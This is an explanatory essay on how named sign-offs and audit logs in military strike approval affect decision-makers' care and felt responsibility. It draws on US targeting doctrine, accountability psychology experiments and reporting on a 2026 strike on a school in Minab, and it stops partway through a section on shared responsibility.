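# Named sign-off, audit logs and individual identifiability in lethal decisions

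## Who decides in a strike, and what is recorded

A named sign-off is a record that ties the approval of a military strike to one identified person, usually a commander. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what people and computer systems did leading up to the strike, which the force keeps for later review. Modern armed forces produce many of both because an air strike involves many people, most of whom work at screens. Officers, lawyers and researchers disagree about how these records affect the decision. Some expect people to judge more carefully if their names will stay on the record, while others expect them to start managing what the record shows.

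The lethal decision chain is the set of people and systems a force uses to find, check, approve and strike a target. A commander in the chain holds engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on that target. The American chain is the easiest to follow because the United States publishes much of its targeting doctrine.

### A planned strike

American doctrine sorts strikes by how much time the staff has to plan them. Deliberate targeting, which can take weeks or months, is for places and people that planners already know about, such as a warehouse where analysts believe an enemy stores rockets.

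Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, first sets objectives and priorities and decides which approvals to delegate. Analysts open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages holding the intelligence, planning and legal material on the warehouse. If the commander thinks the site is easy to misidentify, or that civilians may also use it, intelligence agencies can vet the description. Their answers clarify the risk but do not bind the commander. A validation board then checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may fire), and puts it on a target list. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places, under rules in the Department of Defense's *Damage Estimate Methodology*.

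Specialists called weaponeers choose a munition, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, points out that these estimates cannot account for people who happen to pass by or for secondary explosions, which is a significant omission when the target is a rocket store. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for that theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

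A military lawyer advises during the process. Huntley, who did this job for special operations task forces, insists that the lawyer approves nothing and has no veto. "At the end of the day, the ultimate lawyer is the commander," says a former American commander in The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, an account of targeting in the 2026 war with Iran.

But the commander approves, rejects or amends a whole list of targets, which staff have drafted and ranked for a set period. Operations staff turn the list into tasking orders. In the Iran war, they typically planned about two days ahead. A unit plans the mission and checks that the warehouse still matters and still stands at the location recorded in the folder. Then a crew releases the weapon, and analysts assess the damage. One person's sign-off may therefore cover many targets, and days may pass between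 the signature and the strike.

### An urgent strike

Suppose a drone crew notices an unplanned target, a truck with a rocket launcher on it, parked beside a building. In doctrine, the process for handling such a target is called dynamic targeting and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

The crew and the intelligence analysts find the truck, fix its position, positively identify it and keep a camera on it. The work then moves to a strike cell, a room staffed around the clock, where operations officers, analysts, weaponeers and a lawyer have hours, or sometimes minutes, to answer the same questions as the planners of the warehouse strike. Huntley says the lawyer mostly asks questions, such as how recent a report is and what connects the vehicle to the enemy. The staff check the no-strike list and estimate the harm, and whoever holds engagement authority approves or refuses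 the strike. Operations staff send the order to the crew, who keep checking the identification until they fire.

Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine allows a much shorter approval process when one aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon. In self-defence, the highest-ranking person on the ground may hold the power to approve a strike, which would otherwise belong to a general, and often there is no formal estimate of civilian harm. According to Huntley, most American strikes of the past two decades were dynamic, and reviews have found that mistakes that kill civilians are more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones. Dynamic and self-defence strikes therefore most need a good record, but they also leave people the least time to make one.

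### What each step leaves behind

| Record | What a reviewer can establish from it | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target folder | What intelligence the staff held, and which restrictions applied | Whether the approver opened it, and whether its contents were still true |
| Approval entry | Who approved, under what authority, at what minute | How much thought went into it |
| Voice recording | The words, the tone and the order of the talk on that channel | Talk off the channel, and what listeners understood |
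| Chat log | The exact text and time of each message | Whether anyone read a message before the weapon left |
| Video | Where the camera pointed, and when | What lay outside the frame, who the figures were, what the crew noticed |
| System log | Log-ins, pages opened, alerts, clicks | Who sat at a shared console, and what that person believed |
| Damage assessment | Where the weapon hit and what it destroyed | Why anyone chose the target |

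Recorded speech is probably the most informative of these records. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) uses surviving transcripts of American personnel's conversations to examine how they reasoned about the use of force before a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed as many as 23 civilians. An approval entry would have recorded only the conclusion of that reasoning.

Some records exist only if somebody orders them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Cohen reported for CNN in July (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that analysts finished two stages of damage assessment within a week, which pointed to the United States. Nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence.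 One American official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it, but another source said that both could have run at the same time.

### A name, a log, being identifiable, feeling responsible

A named sign-off or an audit log does not guarantee the other elements of accountability, though people tend to group them all under that word and assume it does. A named sign-off establishes who approved a strike, while an audit log establishes what happened and in what order. The log can do this with account numbers and no names.

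Identifiability is the degree to which a stated audience can trace an act to the person who did it. A squadron commander may know which pilot fired, while the family of the dead will never find out. According to Cohen, after Minab, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviewing the service members involved. Hardly anyone else could have used those interviews to trace who did what.

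Felt responsibility is a person's own sense of having caused an outcome and of having to answer for it. Recording a name in a database does not directly produce it. A general who approves a list of three hundred targets has signed for every one but may feel very little about target 212, while the operator who held the camera on that target signed nothing and may think about it for years. Felt responsibility also differs from accountability in the strict sense, which is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish. A force can keep perfect logs without creating that expectation if nobody expects the logs to be read.

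### The moral buffer

A soldier who shoots someone across a street usually knows who did it. Remote weapons spread the act over several people, most of them far away, and automation adds a machine that appears to have made some of the decisions. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, gave the name "moral buffer" to an interface or process that lets people feel removed from the harm they cause. Cummings distinguished this from the psychologist Albert Bandura's "moral disengagement", in which people switch off their self-censure in order to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is a feature of the equipment or procedure, and it can make disengagement easier even if nobody set out to behave badly.

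Part of the argument concerns distance. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's figures, 70% refused when they could see the victim and 35% when they could not. The victim of a missile fired from a thousand miles away is also out of sight. The rest of the argument concerns how people treat computers. They ask what the autopilot "wants", and they tend to accept a computer's advice without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Cummings imagines a doctor who uses prognostic software and says that the computer, not the doctor, turned off the life support. Cummings also objected to a cheerful cartoon dog in the help function of a military planning tool. In the Iraq war, operators of the Patriot air-defence system had ten seconds to veto the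 computer's solution, and Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three.

This is an argument by analogy, and Cummings claimed only that such buffers are possible. Milgram's volunteers were not officers with their own authority. Drones also complicate the point about distance, since a crew an ocean away may watch one house for days and see it in more detail than bomber crews saw their targets.

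The part about machines has nonetheless become more pressing. A European general described to The Economist a move from ten targets a day to 300, with an aspiration of 3,000, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes software that helped to pick the priority targets. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the official American position is that commanders and operators stay responsible however much of the work a machine does. That position establishes who must answer for a strike, but it cannot determine what those people feel. The same article warns that human oversight can become nominal at high volume.

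### One approval, field by field

If a buffer separates the person from the act, a record might reconnect them, though how well depends on what it contains. Here is an invented record for the truck with the launcher.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Approved by | Col. M. Averill, strike cell |
| Authority | Standing delegation for offensive dynamic strikes with no expected civilian deaths |
| Times | Request 14:21, approval 14:32, release 14:36 |
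| On the screen | Drone video, map, first page of the target folder |
| Age of information | Video live; informant's report nine hours old; imagery behind the label "storage" on the adjoining building fourteen months old |
| Doubts raised | 14:27, analyst by chat: two small figures at the north door, possibly children. Crew watched for three minutes, saw nobody |
| Reason for approval | Launcher likely to move before dark; small warhead should spare the building |

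Colonel Averill held the authority, so Averill's name belongs in the "Approved by" field. But an analyst identified the truck, a weaponeer chose the warhead and a lawyer advised. If the form leaves them out, a reader may think Averill acted alone. If they all sign, Averill's signature becomes one among several. It is not clear which version would make Averill think harder.

The authority recorded for a strike determines which safeguards apply. Huntley repeats a *New York Times* accusation that personnel in some strike cells labelled offensive strikes as self-defence because self-defence carries fewer restrictions. A reviewer can test the label only if the record also contains the facts behind it.

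Colonel Averill approved the strike eleven minutes after the request came in, and may have spent far less time than that considering it if two other strikes were running. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, reports that the Iran campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many of the approvals for those strikes must have come earlier, from planned lists. The commentary favours making the judgment in advance, with full information and no time pressure. The record of a strike approved this way would need the time of that earlier judgment as well as the time of launch.

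The system can log what it displayed, but not what anyone took in. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike built from technology already in use. The software logs each piece of evidence behind a man's risk score. The analyst has three minutes, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score, and command quickly signs off. Every entry in the log could be accurate even though the analyst did not review all the evidence.

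**Age of information.** This was the field that mattered at Minab. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, the school was fenced off from the neighbouring naval base between 2013 and 2016, but the target data still labelled it as part of the base in 2026. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN's sources, reports that the targeting platform alerted users to re-verify old intelligence and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for speed. A date on the form would have made it harder to claim ignorance afterwards, but it is much less clear that it would have stopped anyone, since the alerts did not.

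**Doubts raised.** The analyst's message is on record here because the analyst typed it. Had the analyst only said it aloud, the box would be empty, and a reviewer couldn't tell whether anyone had raised a doubt. Doubts also get lost between systems. According to one of CNN's sources, a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the Minab site, but the finding never reached the target database.

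**Reason for approval.** If Colonel Averill entered the reason at 14:32, before anyone knew the result, it is evidence of what the colonel thought, or at least was willing to write down, whereas the same sentence entered the next morning is a defence of the decision. If the form offers a drop-down menu, officers will select "valid military target" every time.

### Where the views part

One view of records like Averill's is that people who expect to be named and questioned look harder before they approve a strike. Another is that this expectation leads them to protect themselves, by following procedure for its own sake or by keeping their doubts out of the chat. A third is that, whatever the effect on judgment, a state owes the record to the families of the dead and to the law, which can require it to investigate. People disagree about whether the prospect of review changes the decision at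 14:32 or only the paperwork around it. They also disagree about who should be able to see Averill's name, whether reviewers should judge the colonel on the procedure or on who turned out to be behind the north door, and whether a prosecutor may use what the colonel wrote.

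## The case that naming the decision-maker makes judgment more careful

People who want a named decision-maker for every strike worry that people judge less carefully when many of them share a decision and, as Cummings warned, the process lets them feel removed from the harm. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) raises a similar concern, that layers of computation let leaders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned".

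Supporters think a named sign-off helps in two ways. The officer can't hide behind the group, because the record shows who approved the strike. And an officer who expects to be questioned will consider the same questions before approving it. Colonel Averill, the invented commander from the truck strike, might read the analyst's message about possible children, imagine an investigator asking why the crew watched for only three minutes, find no good answer, and tell them to keep watching. The record would then have affected the decision before anyone read it. Supporters need only assume that busy officers take fewer shortcuts when they expect questions, not that officers are callous.

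### Effort in a group

*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) tested how hard people try when they can hide in a group. The researchers asked people to clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups, and each person made less noise in a group. Poor coordination caused some of the loss. To separate that from reduced effort, the researchers gave volunteers blindfolds and headphones and let them believe that others were shouting too, when in fact each was shouting alone. Volunteers who thought they had one partner shouted 82% as hard as they did by themselves, and those who thought they had five shouted 74% as hard. The researchers called this drop in effort social loafing.

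Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981), in *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing*, then varied whether volunteers believed their individual output could be measured. Volunteers again shouted less in groups, but the loafing disappeared when the researchers led them to believe that the equipment could pick out each person's noise. In a second experiment, volunteers who believed that nobody could ever measure their own output made little effort even when they shouted alone. So people slackened mainly because they thought nobody could tell what they had contributed, not because they were in a group.

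This applies to one real danger in a strike cell, that a reviewer will sign because four others already have. But shouting depends only on effort and has no wrong answer, while an officer can work very hard on a target and still misidentify it.

### Explaining oneself to a stranger

In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, asked students to write down their thoughts on controversial issues such as capital punishment. Some believed their answers would stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative, or a person whose politics they did not know. Tetlock then had the answers scored for "integrative complexity", which is roughly how far a writer sees several sides of a question and connects them. A 2017 Government Executive interview about presidents' speeches lists words like "however" and "although"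 as signs of it, and words like "moreover" as signs against it.

Students who knew their listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's, and their reasoning was no more complex than the anonymous students'. Only the students who didn't know their listener's politics reasoned in more complex ways. They couldn't predict which objections they would face, so they had to prepare for several.

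Complex reasoning can still be wrong. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) measured accuracy, using a task with right answers. Participants read real people's answers to 16 items on a personality questionnaire and predicted how those people had answered other items. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Of the classic experiments, this is probably the closest to identifying a target, where overconfidence can kill the wrong person.

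A commander may be approving strikes an hour after losing soldiers, so anger is another reason to want officers to expect questions. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed participants either a video clip chosen to make them angry or a neutral one. In what looked like a separate study, the participants then judged fictional cases in which one person's conduct had harmed another. Some expected to justify their judgments and others were anonymous. Among the anonymous participants, those angered by the video chose harsher punishments, even though the cases had nothing to do with it. Accountable participants were no less angry, but they relied more on whether the wrongdoer had acted freely. If the result carries over to war, accountability might keep Averill's anger from affecting the approval, though it would not reduce the anger itself.

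### What kind of audience it takes

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability produces careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should know the subject, care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

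People need to know that they will have to explain a decision before they start weighing the evidence, because afterwards they defend what they have already concluded. In another of Tetlock's experiments from 1983, students read the evidence in a murder case, and those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Telling students beforehand that they would have to justify it prevented this, but telling them only after they had read the evidence did not help. This suggests that a standing rule that every approval will be logged and sampled for review is much better than an inquiry that a force announces after a strike has gone wrong.

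Armed forces will find it harder to provide an audience whose views are unknown. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger predicted in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989) that people who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, will take the easy route of saying what the audience finds acceptable. Averill surely knows what the general thinks about letting launchers escape. A reviewer from outside the command, whom Averill has never met, would be more like the stranger in Tetlock's experiment.

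Such a reviewer may lack legitimacy, though. Officers might accept hard questions from someone who has run a strike cell and resent the same questions from someone who hasn't. According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability can fail or backfire when people think the questioner has no right to ask. A reviewer can show an interest in process by asking what Averill checked before the strike, regardless of who was behind the door.

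Thinking harder does not always improve judgment. Lerner and Tetlock's *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003) sets out a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability can make bias worse because conscientious people try to use all the information in front of them. In another 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked students to predict a fellow student's grades. Irrelevant personal details diluted the effect of the useful evidence, more so among students who expected to justify their predictions. A target folder can contain many irrelevant details, and an anxious approver may give some weight to all of them.

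### Feeling like the author of an act

None of this measures how responsible people feel, and asking them is unreliable. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* warns that people who have hurt someone may play down their own agency to escape blame.

Psychologists use people's estimates of short time intervals as an indirect measure of the "sense of agency", the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. When people press a key deliberately and a tone follows, the gap seems shorter to them than when something else moves their finger. The sense of agency is close to felt responsibility but not the same, since people can feel that they caused an accident without thinking they must answer for it.

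Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, seated volunteers in pairs. One of them, the "agent", could earn a little extra by pressing a key that took money from the other or gave the other a painful shock. They swapped roles, so both knew how it felt to be the victim. Sometimes the agent chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside the agent and gave an order on each trial. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. Agents estimated the gap at 370 milliseconds on average when they had chosen and 437 when they had obeyed, which suggests that they felt less agency under orders. In a second experiment, agents rated their own responsibility at 87% when they chose and 35% when they obeyed. Agents gave longer time estimates under orders whether or not a given order was to do harm.

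Giving orders apparently reduces a person's sense of agency, as taking them does. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and sense of agency was reduced both in commanders who gave orders and in agents who followed them. If a strike cell works the same way, the crew and the colonel could each feel that the act belongs mainly to the other. That is a decent argument for fixing responsibility by name, although the experiment did not test named sign-off.

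The military version of the experiment is more encouraging for supporters. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, first compared 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium with 39 civilian students. As usual, the civilians showed a weaker sense of agency when obeying orders than when choosing freely. The cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets had about five years of officer training, which included learning to answer for their own actions and for the orders they gave. When choosing freely, they showed a stronger sense of agency than the privates, who had served for about as long. Their brains also responded more strongly to the tone, even under orders.

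The researchers suggest that training people to be accountable may restore a sense of agency that military hierarchy wears down. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The senior cadets' time estimates did not differ significantly from the junior cadets'. The senior cadets were also far better educated than the privates, and the researchers compared different people at one moment instead of following the same people through training. The measure is also sensitive to superficial things. In *Does the cowl make the monk?*, participants who were free to choose showed a stronger sense of agency in a military uniform than in their own clothes. *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), a brain-scanning study, found no reliable difference between military participants and civilians. Cleeremans, one of the researchers on that study, raised the possibility in BIAL Foundation's *Do we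 feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025) that people who only carry out orders would give different results.

A stronger feeling of responsibility helps victims only if it changes what people do. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, ordered 53 officer cadets to shock another person and told them plainly that they were free to refuse. The cadets refused less often than the 56 civilians in the comparison group. Cadets who said they had felt more responsible refused more often, but the correlation was modest, at about 0.3, and weaker than the one for feeling bad or sorry. The cadets reported these feelings in a questionnaire afterwards, so it is hard to know whether feeling responsible led to the refusals or the other way round.

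*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) tested conditions closer to those of a strike cell. Its 31 cadets played drone operators on a battlefield shown as a grid on a screen. Leaving an enemy alone would lead to five allied deaths, while attacking might kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. The computer gave the cadets almost no help at first, then a scale that showed the risk or a direct recommendation. They rated their responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, at 84 with the least help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Yet the share of attacks did not change significantly, and cadets chose the option with the lower expected losses slightly more often with the recommendation than with the risk scale.

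That counts against the argument, because felt responsibility fell a good deal without the decisions getting worse. However, the computer's recommendations in that task were sound. In a follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets worked with an aggressive or a conservative AI. The AI's advice swayed their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either type. A drop in felt responsibility may do little harm when the machine is right but a lot when it is wrong, although neither experiment settles this.

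### A machine that asks for a name

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried with two colleagues to build the acceptance of responsibility into a weapon's software. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed a "responsibility advisor" for robots that can select and attack targets. Before a mission, the operator goes through five steps:

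1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The software shows, one at a time and in plain language, the obligations under which the robot may use lethal force. The operator accepts each one and sees related cases from the news.
4. The software shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
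5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility. The software then passes the rules to an "ethical governor", the component that stops the robot from firing when the rules forbid it.

The designers also made it harder to override the governor when it forbids a shot. An operator who wants to fire anyway must read an explanation of each rule the shot would break and check it off. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must authorise the override with a separate code. The software then notifies higher authorities, and Arkin and colleagues also wanted it to send a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Stopping the robot from firing requires no second person or explanation. The designers even considered leaving out the override that permits a shot, so that the system could err only on the side of holding fire.

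The override fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions fairly well. The operator knows before acting that outsiders with a legitimate interest will hear about it, and Arkin and colleagues expected this knowledge to make the decision "a well-considered one". Routine acceptance seems to fit less well. An operator types a name before the mission, perhaps long before the robot encounters any particular person, and after enough missions may accept the obligations without reading them, as most people do with software licences.

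Arkin and colleagues tested only whether the prototype advisor displayed the right warnings. An experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios based on real events. In one, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the advisor correctly displayed a warning that attacking them there was forbidden. The researchers planned to measure whether the advisor made users follow the rules more closely, but the 2009 report has no results on that.

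### Whether a signature does anything by itself

A typed name could make people more careful because someone may later ask them about the decision, or because the act of signing might remind them of their standards. For several years, the second idea seemed to have striking evidence behind it. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) compared people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form with those who signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, participants reported their own scores on a puzzle task for money, and 37% of those who signed first overstated their earnings, against 79% of those who signed at the end. In a field experiment with an insurance company, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, which looked like honesty because higher mileage would have raised their premiums. The equivalent for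 Averill would be to sign when opening the request at 14:21 instead of when approving it at 14:32, which would require no extra work. Government agencies tried similar changes to their own forms.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five original researchers, ran five variations of the experiment with 4,559 people and a close repeat of the laboratory version with 1,235. Signing first made no difference to honesty in any of them. The following year, the research-integrity blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, unlike the distances people really drive. The journal retracted the 2012 paper a few weeks later.

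The failed claim was that where people sign a form affects how honestly they then report. Nobody in these studies had to make a difficult decision, so the failure can't show that signatures are useless for judgment. But it removes the best-known reason to think that signing has a moral effect of its own. If Averill's name on the approval does any good, that is probably because Averill expects to be questioned about it later.

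### From the laboratory to the strike cell

The people in these experiments risked very little. Tetlock's students expected a conversation with a stranger who had no power over their careers. The cadets in the drone task knew that the grey squares were not soldiers, and the bystanders they had to protect were allied troops, not civilians. In the shock experiments, everybody had consented. The results therefore don't show how being named would affect someone who is about to kill. That person may already be thinking as hard as they can, in which case a name on a form would add nothing. Or the stakes might make the prospect of being questioned matter far more to them than it did to a student.

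Lack of time is a more definite problem. Accountability helped the students because it made them think more, and they had time to do so. Averill had eleven minutes at most, and a commander who signs a long list has far less for each target. Repetition may also weaken the effect. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, while an officer who has signed two hundred approvals without being questioned has good reason to stop expecting questions. The argument needs a comparison of officers approving the same strikes with and without their names attached, and none of the experiments made one.

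A different caution applies to the sense-of-agency results. Medical Xpress (2020), reporting on the Belgian military study, relayed the researchers' warning that a reduced feeling of agency is separate from legal or moral responsibility. A private who feels like a bystander may still be guilty, and feeling fully responsible for a strike does not guarantee that an officer chose the right building.

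There is also some evidence on what happens when the audience has real power. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), writing about American intelligence agencies, called accountability "more mantra than panacea", although Tetlock's own experiments are much of the reason people believe in it. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, a task close to their ordinary work. Accountability affected these professionals quite differently from people in the laboratory. It sometimes led them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

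## The case that records make people protect themselves

Critics of named sign-off can accept that Colonel Averill will think harder with an investigator in mind, but they worry that the extra thought may go into self-protection. An officer can spend eleven minutes working out whether the figures at the north door are children, or considering how the approval will look later if they turn out to be. Critics also doubt that the officer who signed is the right person to blame when a strike goes wrong, because so much of what Averill relied on came from other people and from machines.

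### Saying what the audience wants to hear

In 1989, Tetlock and colleagues ran a variant of Tetlock's 1983 experiment with 325 people and four political issues. They again compared anonymous participants with people who expected a liberal, a conservative or an unknown listener. Those who expected a listener signed their names. The researchers presented the signature as a convenience, but wanted it to make people feel more accountable. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a seven-point scale, and half did so afterwards.

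Among participants who wrote first, the anonymous ones averaged 4.80, where a higher number means a more liberal view. Those expecting a liberal listener averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative one averaged 4.37. The researchers had thought this shift might be nearly automatic, but participants who marked their positions straight away barely shifted. The conformity therefore seems to have come from thinking, as people imagined how the listener saw the issue and adopted some of that view. This weakens the hope that more time will protect an officer from the general's opinions.

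Some people only pretend to agree with their audience. In the Government Executive interview, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience's views and snap back once the audience has gone. An officer who voices doubts about a target over dinner but never records them in the log would be doing this.

If the general hates letting launchers escape, Averill may find the case for firing more persuasive than it is. After a scandal over civilian deaths, the same general may want no risk at all, and then the truck will look doubtful to Averill even though nothing has changed at the north door.

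The advertising simulation in *Do the Right Thing* offers little reassurance that professionals are harder to sway than students. When participants had to answer for their predictions, account staff gave the research in front of them more weight, while creative staff gave it less. Accountability also made participants more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. Tetlock and Kim had found the opposite using personality questionnaires, and it is hard to say which result would hold for officers.

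### Defending a choice already made

People who have committed to a position tend to put their effort into justifying it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Tetlock and colleagues looked for it by scoring the integrative complexity of people's written thoughts, where 1 means the writer saw only one side of an issue and 3 means the writer saw at least two. Anonymous participants scored about the same whether they wrote before committing to a position (1.56) or after (1.64). Accountable participants who had already committed scored lower, between 1.32 and 1.47 depending on the listener. So commitment narrowed people's thinking only when they had an audience. The differences are small, and nearly everyone's notes were fairly one-sided.

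These participants knew before they marked the scale that they would have to justify their views. Lerner and Tetlock's advice to warn people in advance therefore seems to help only with the thinking they do before making up their minds. If Averill decides at 14:30 and types a reason at 14:32, the reason may already be partly a defence, even though nobody yet knows how the strike will turn out.

People also commit themselves well before the approval. Suppose the crew log a positive identification of the launcher at 14:20. When the analyst's message about possible children arrives at 14:27, it is an objection to a strike that several people are already preparing under their own names. An investigator would like to read "Crew watched for three minutes, saw nobody", so an officer writing for the investigator has a reason to prefer that to "Crew watched one door for three minutes and could not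 see inside". The longer version might be just as true, and it would be more useful to the person deciding.

Bolstering can also make people persist with a bad decision. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. An officer who has spent a week telling headquarters that a house is an enemy command post is in a similar position when the evidence weakens.

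### Delay and passing the decision on

A person who fears blame can also avoid deciding. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. If such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

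They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, which supporters of named sign-off usually see as a good sign. Evidently people can see every side of a question and use that as a reason not to answer it. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) treats evasion and the search for a complex compromise as separate ways of coping with accountability, but evasion and complex thought went together in the drug experiment.

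Something similar may happen among real drug regulators. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries too much about approving a bad drug compared with holding back a good one, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalled having human insulin ready for approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look" if anything went wrong after so quick an approval. This is one person's memory, and it appears in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on a site critical of the agency.

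An important difference from the drug case is that a colonel who delays a strike leaves people alive, at least near the target, while a regulator who delays a drug leaves patients untreated. Many people who worry about civilian deaths would welcome a named sign-off that made officers hesitate. Critics can answer that the launcher may be used to kill someone else by evening, and that if the decision is passed up to a general, the general will have seen less of the video.

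They can also point out that protecting oneself does not always mean holding fire. If Averill's superiors forgive a mistaken strike more easily than a missed launcher, approving the strike is safer for Averill's career. A named record could make an officer more or less likely to approve a strike, probably depending on which mistake the command punishes.

### How common defensive decisions are

The best figures come from a German public administration. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), defined a defensive decision as one in which a manager passes over the best option for the organisation and picks one that protects the manager. They asked 950 managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of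 their decisions were defensive.

In 35% of the examples the managers gave, the motive was to avoid conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% it was pressure from above. One manager hired a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted that person. Few managers were thinking about lawsuits, unlike the doctors who practise defensive medicine. If officers are like these managers, promising not to prosecute them would leave much of the problem in place.

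The survey relied on managers' reports about themselves, and the invitation went down the hierarchy from boss to boss, so any boss who feared the answers could choose not to forward it. Artinger and colleagues think their figures are therefore too low. They also did not compare managers who signed their decisions with managers who did not. Their most relevant questions were about how a team treats mistakes, for instance whether it first looks for the person responsible. Managers in teams with a more constructive attitude to mistakes reported fewer defensive decisions, with a modest correlation of about 0.3. The survey can't show whether named logs, which make the person responsible much easier to find, also make teams more inclined to look for that person.

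One illustration from the research applies well to the strike cell. Some managers hire consultants after making up their minds, so that they can blame someone else if the plan fails. Averill has a lawyer in the room, and an officer who wants cover can ask "Any legal objection?", hear "No", and log that legal concurred. A lawyer who suspects this motive will answer more narrowly the next time and volunteer less. Averill then gets less help from legal advice, even though the log shows more of it than before.

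A completed form can also protect the approver from blame. If somebody enters "fourteen months" in the field for the age of the imagery, an approver who is checking for blank fields will see nothing wrong, though imagery that old should have prompted a request for a new picture. Averill would have approved because the record was complete, and could defend the approval by pointing to the record.

### Many hands

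Suppose the strike goes ahead and kills two children in the adjoining building. The approval entry has one name on it. But an analyst had labelled the building "storage" more than a year earlier, nobody had updated the label, an informant's report was nine hours old, and a general had delegated the authority to approve such strikes on the assumption that they would kill no civilians.

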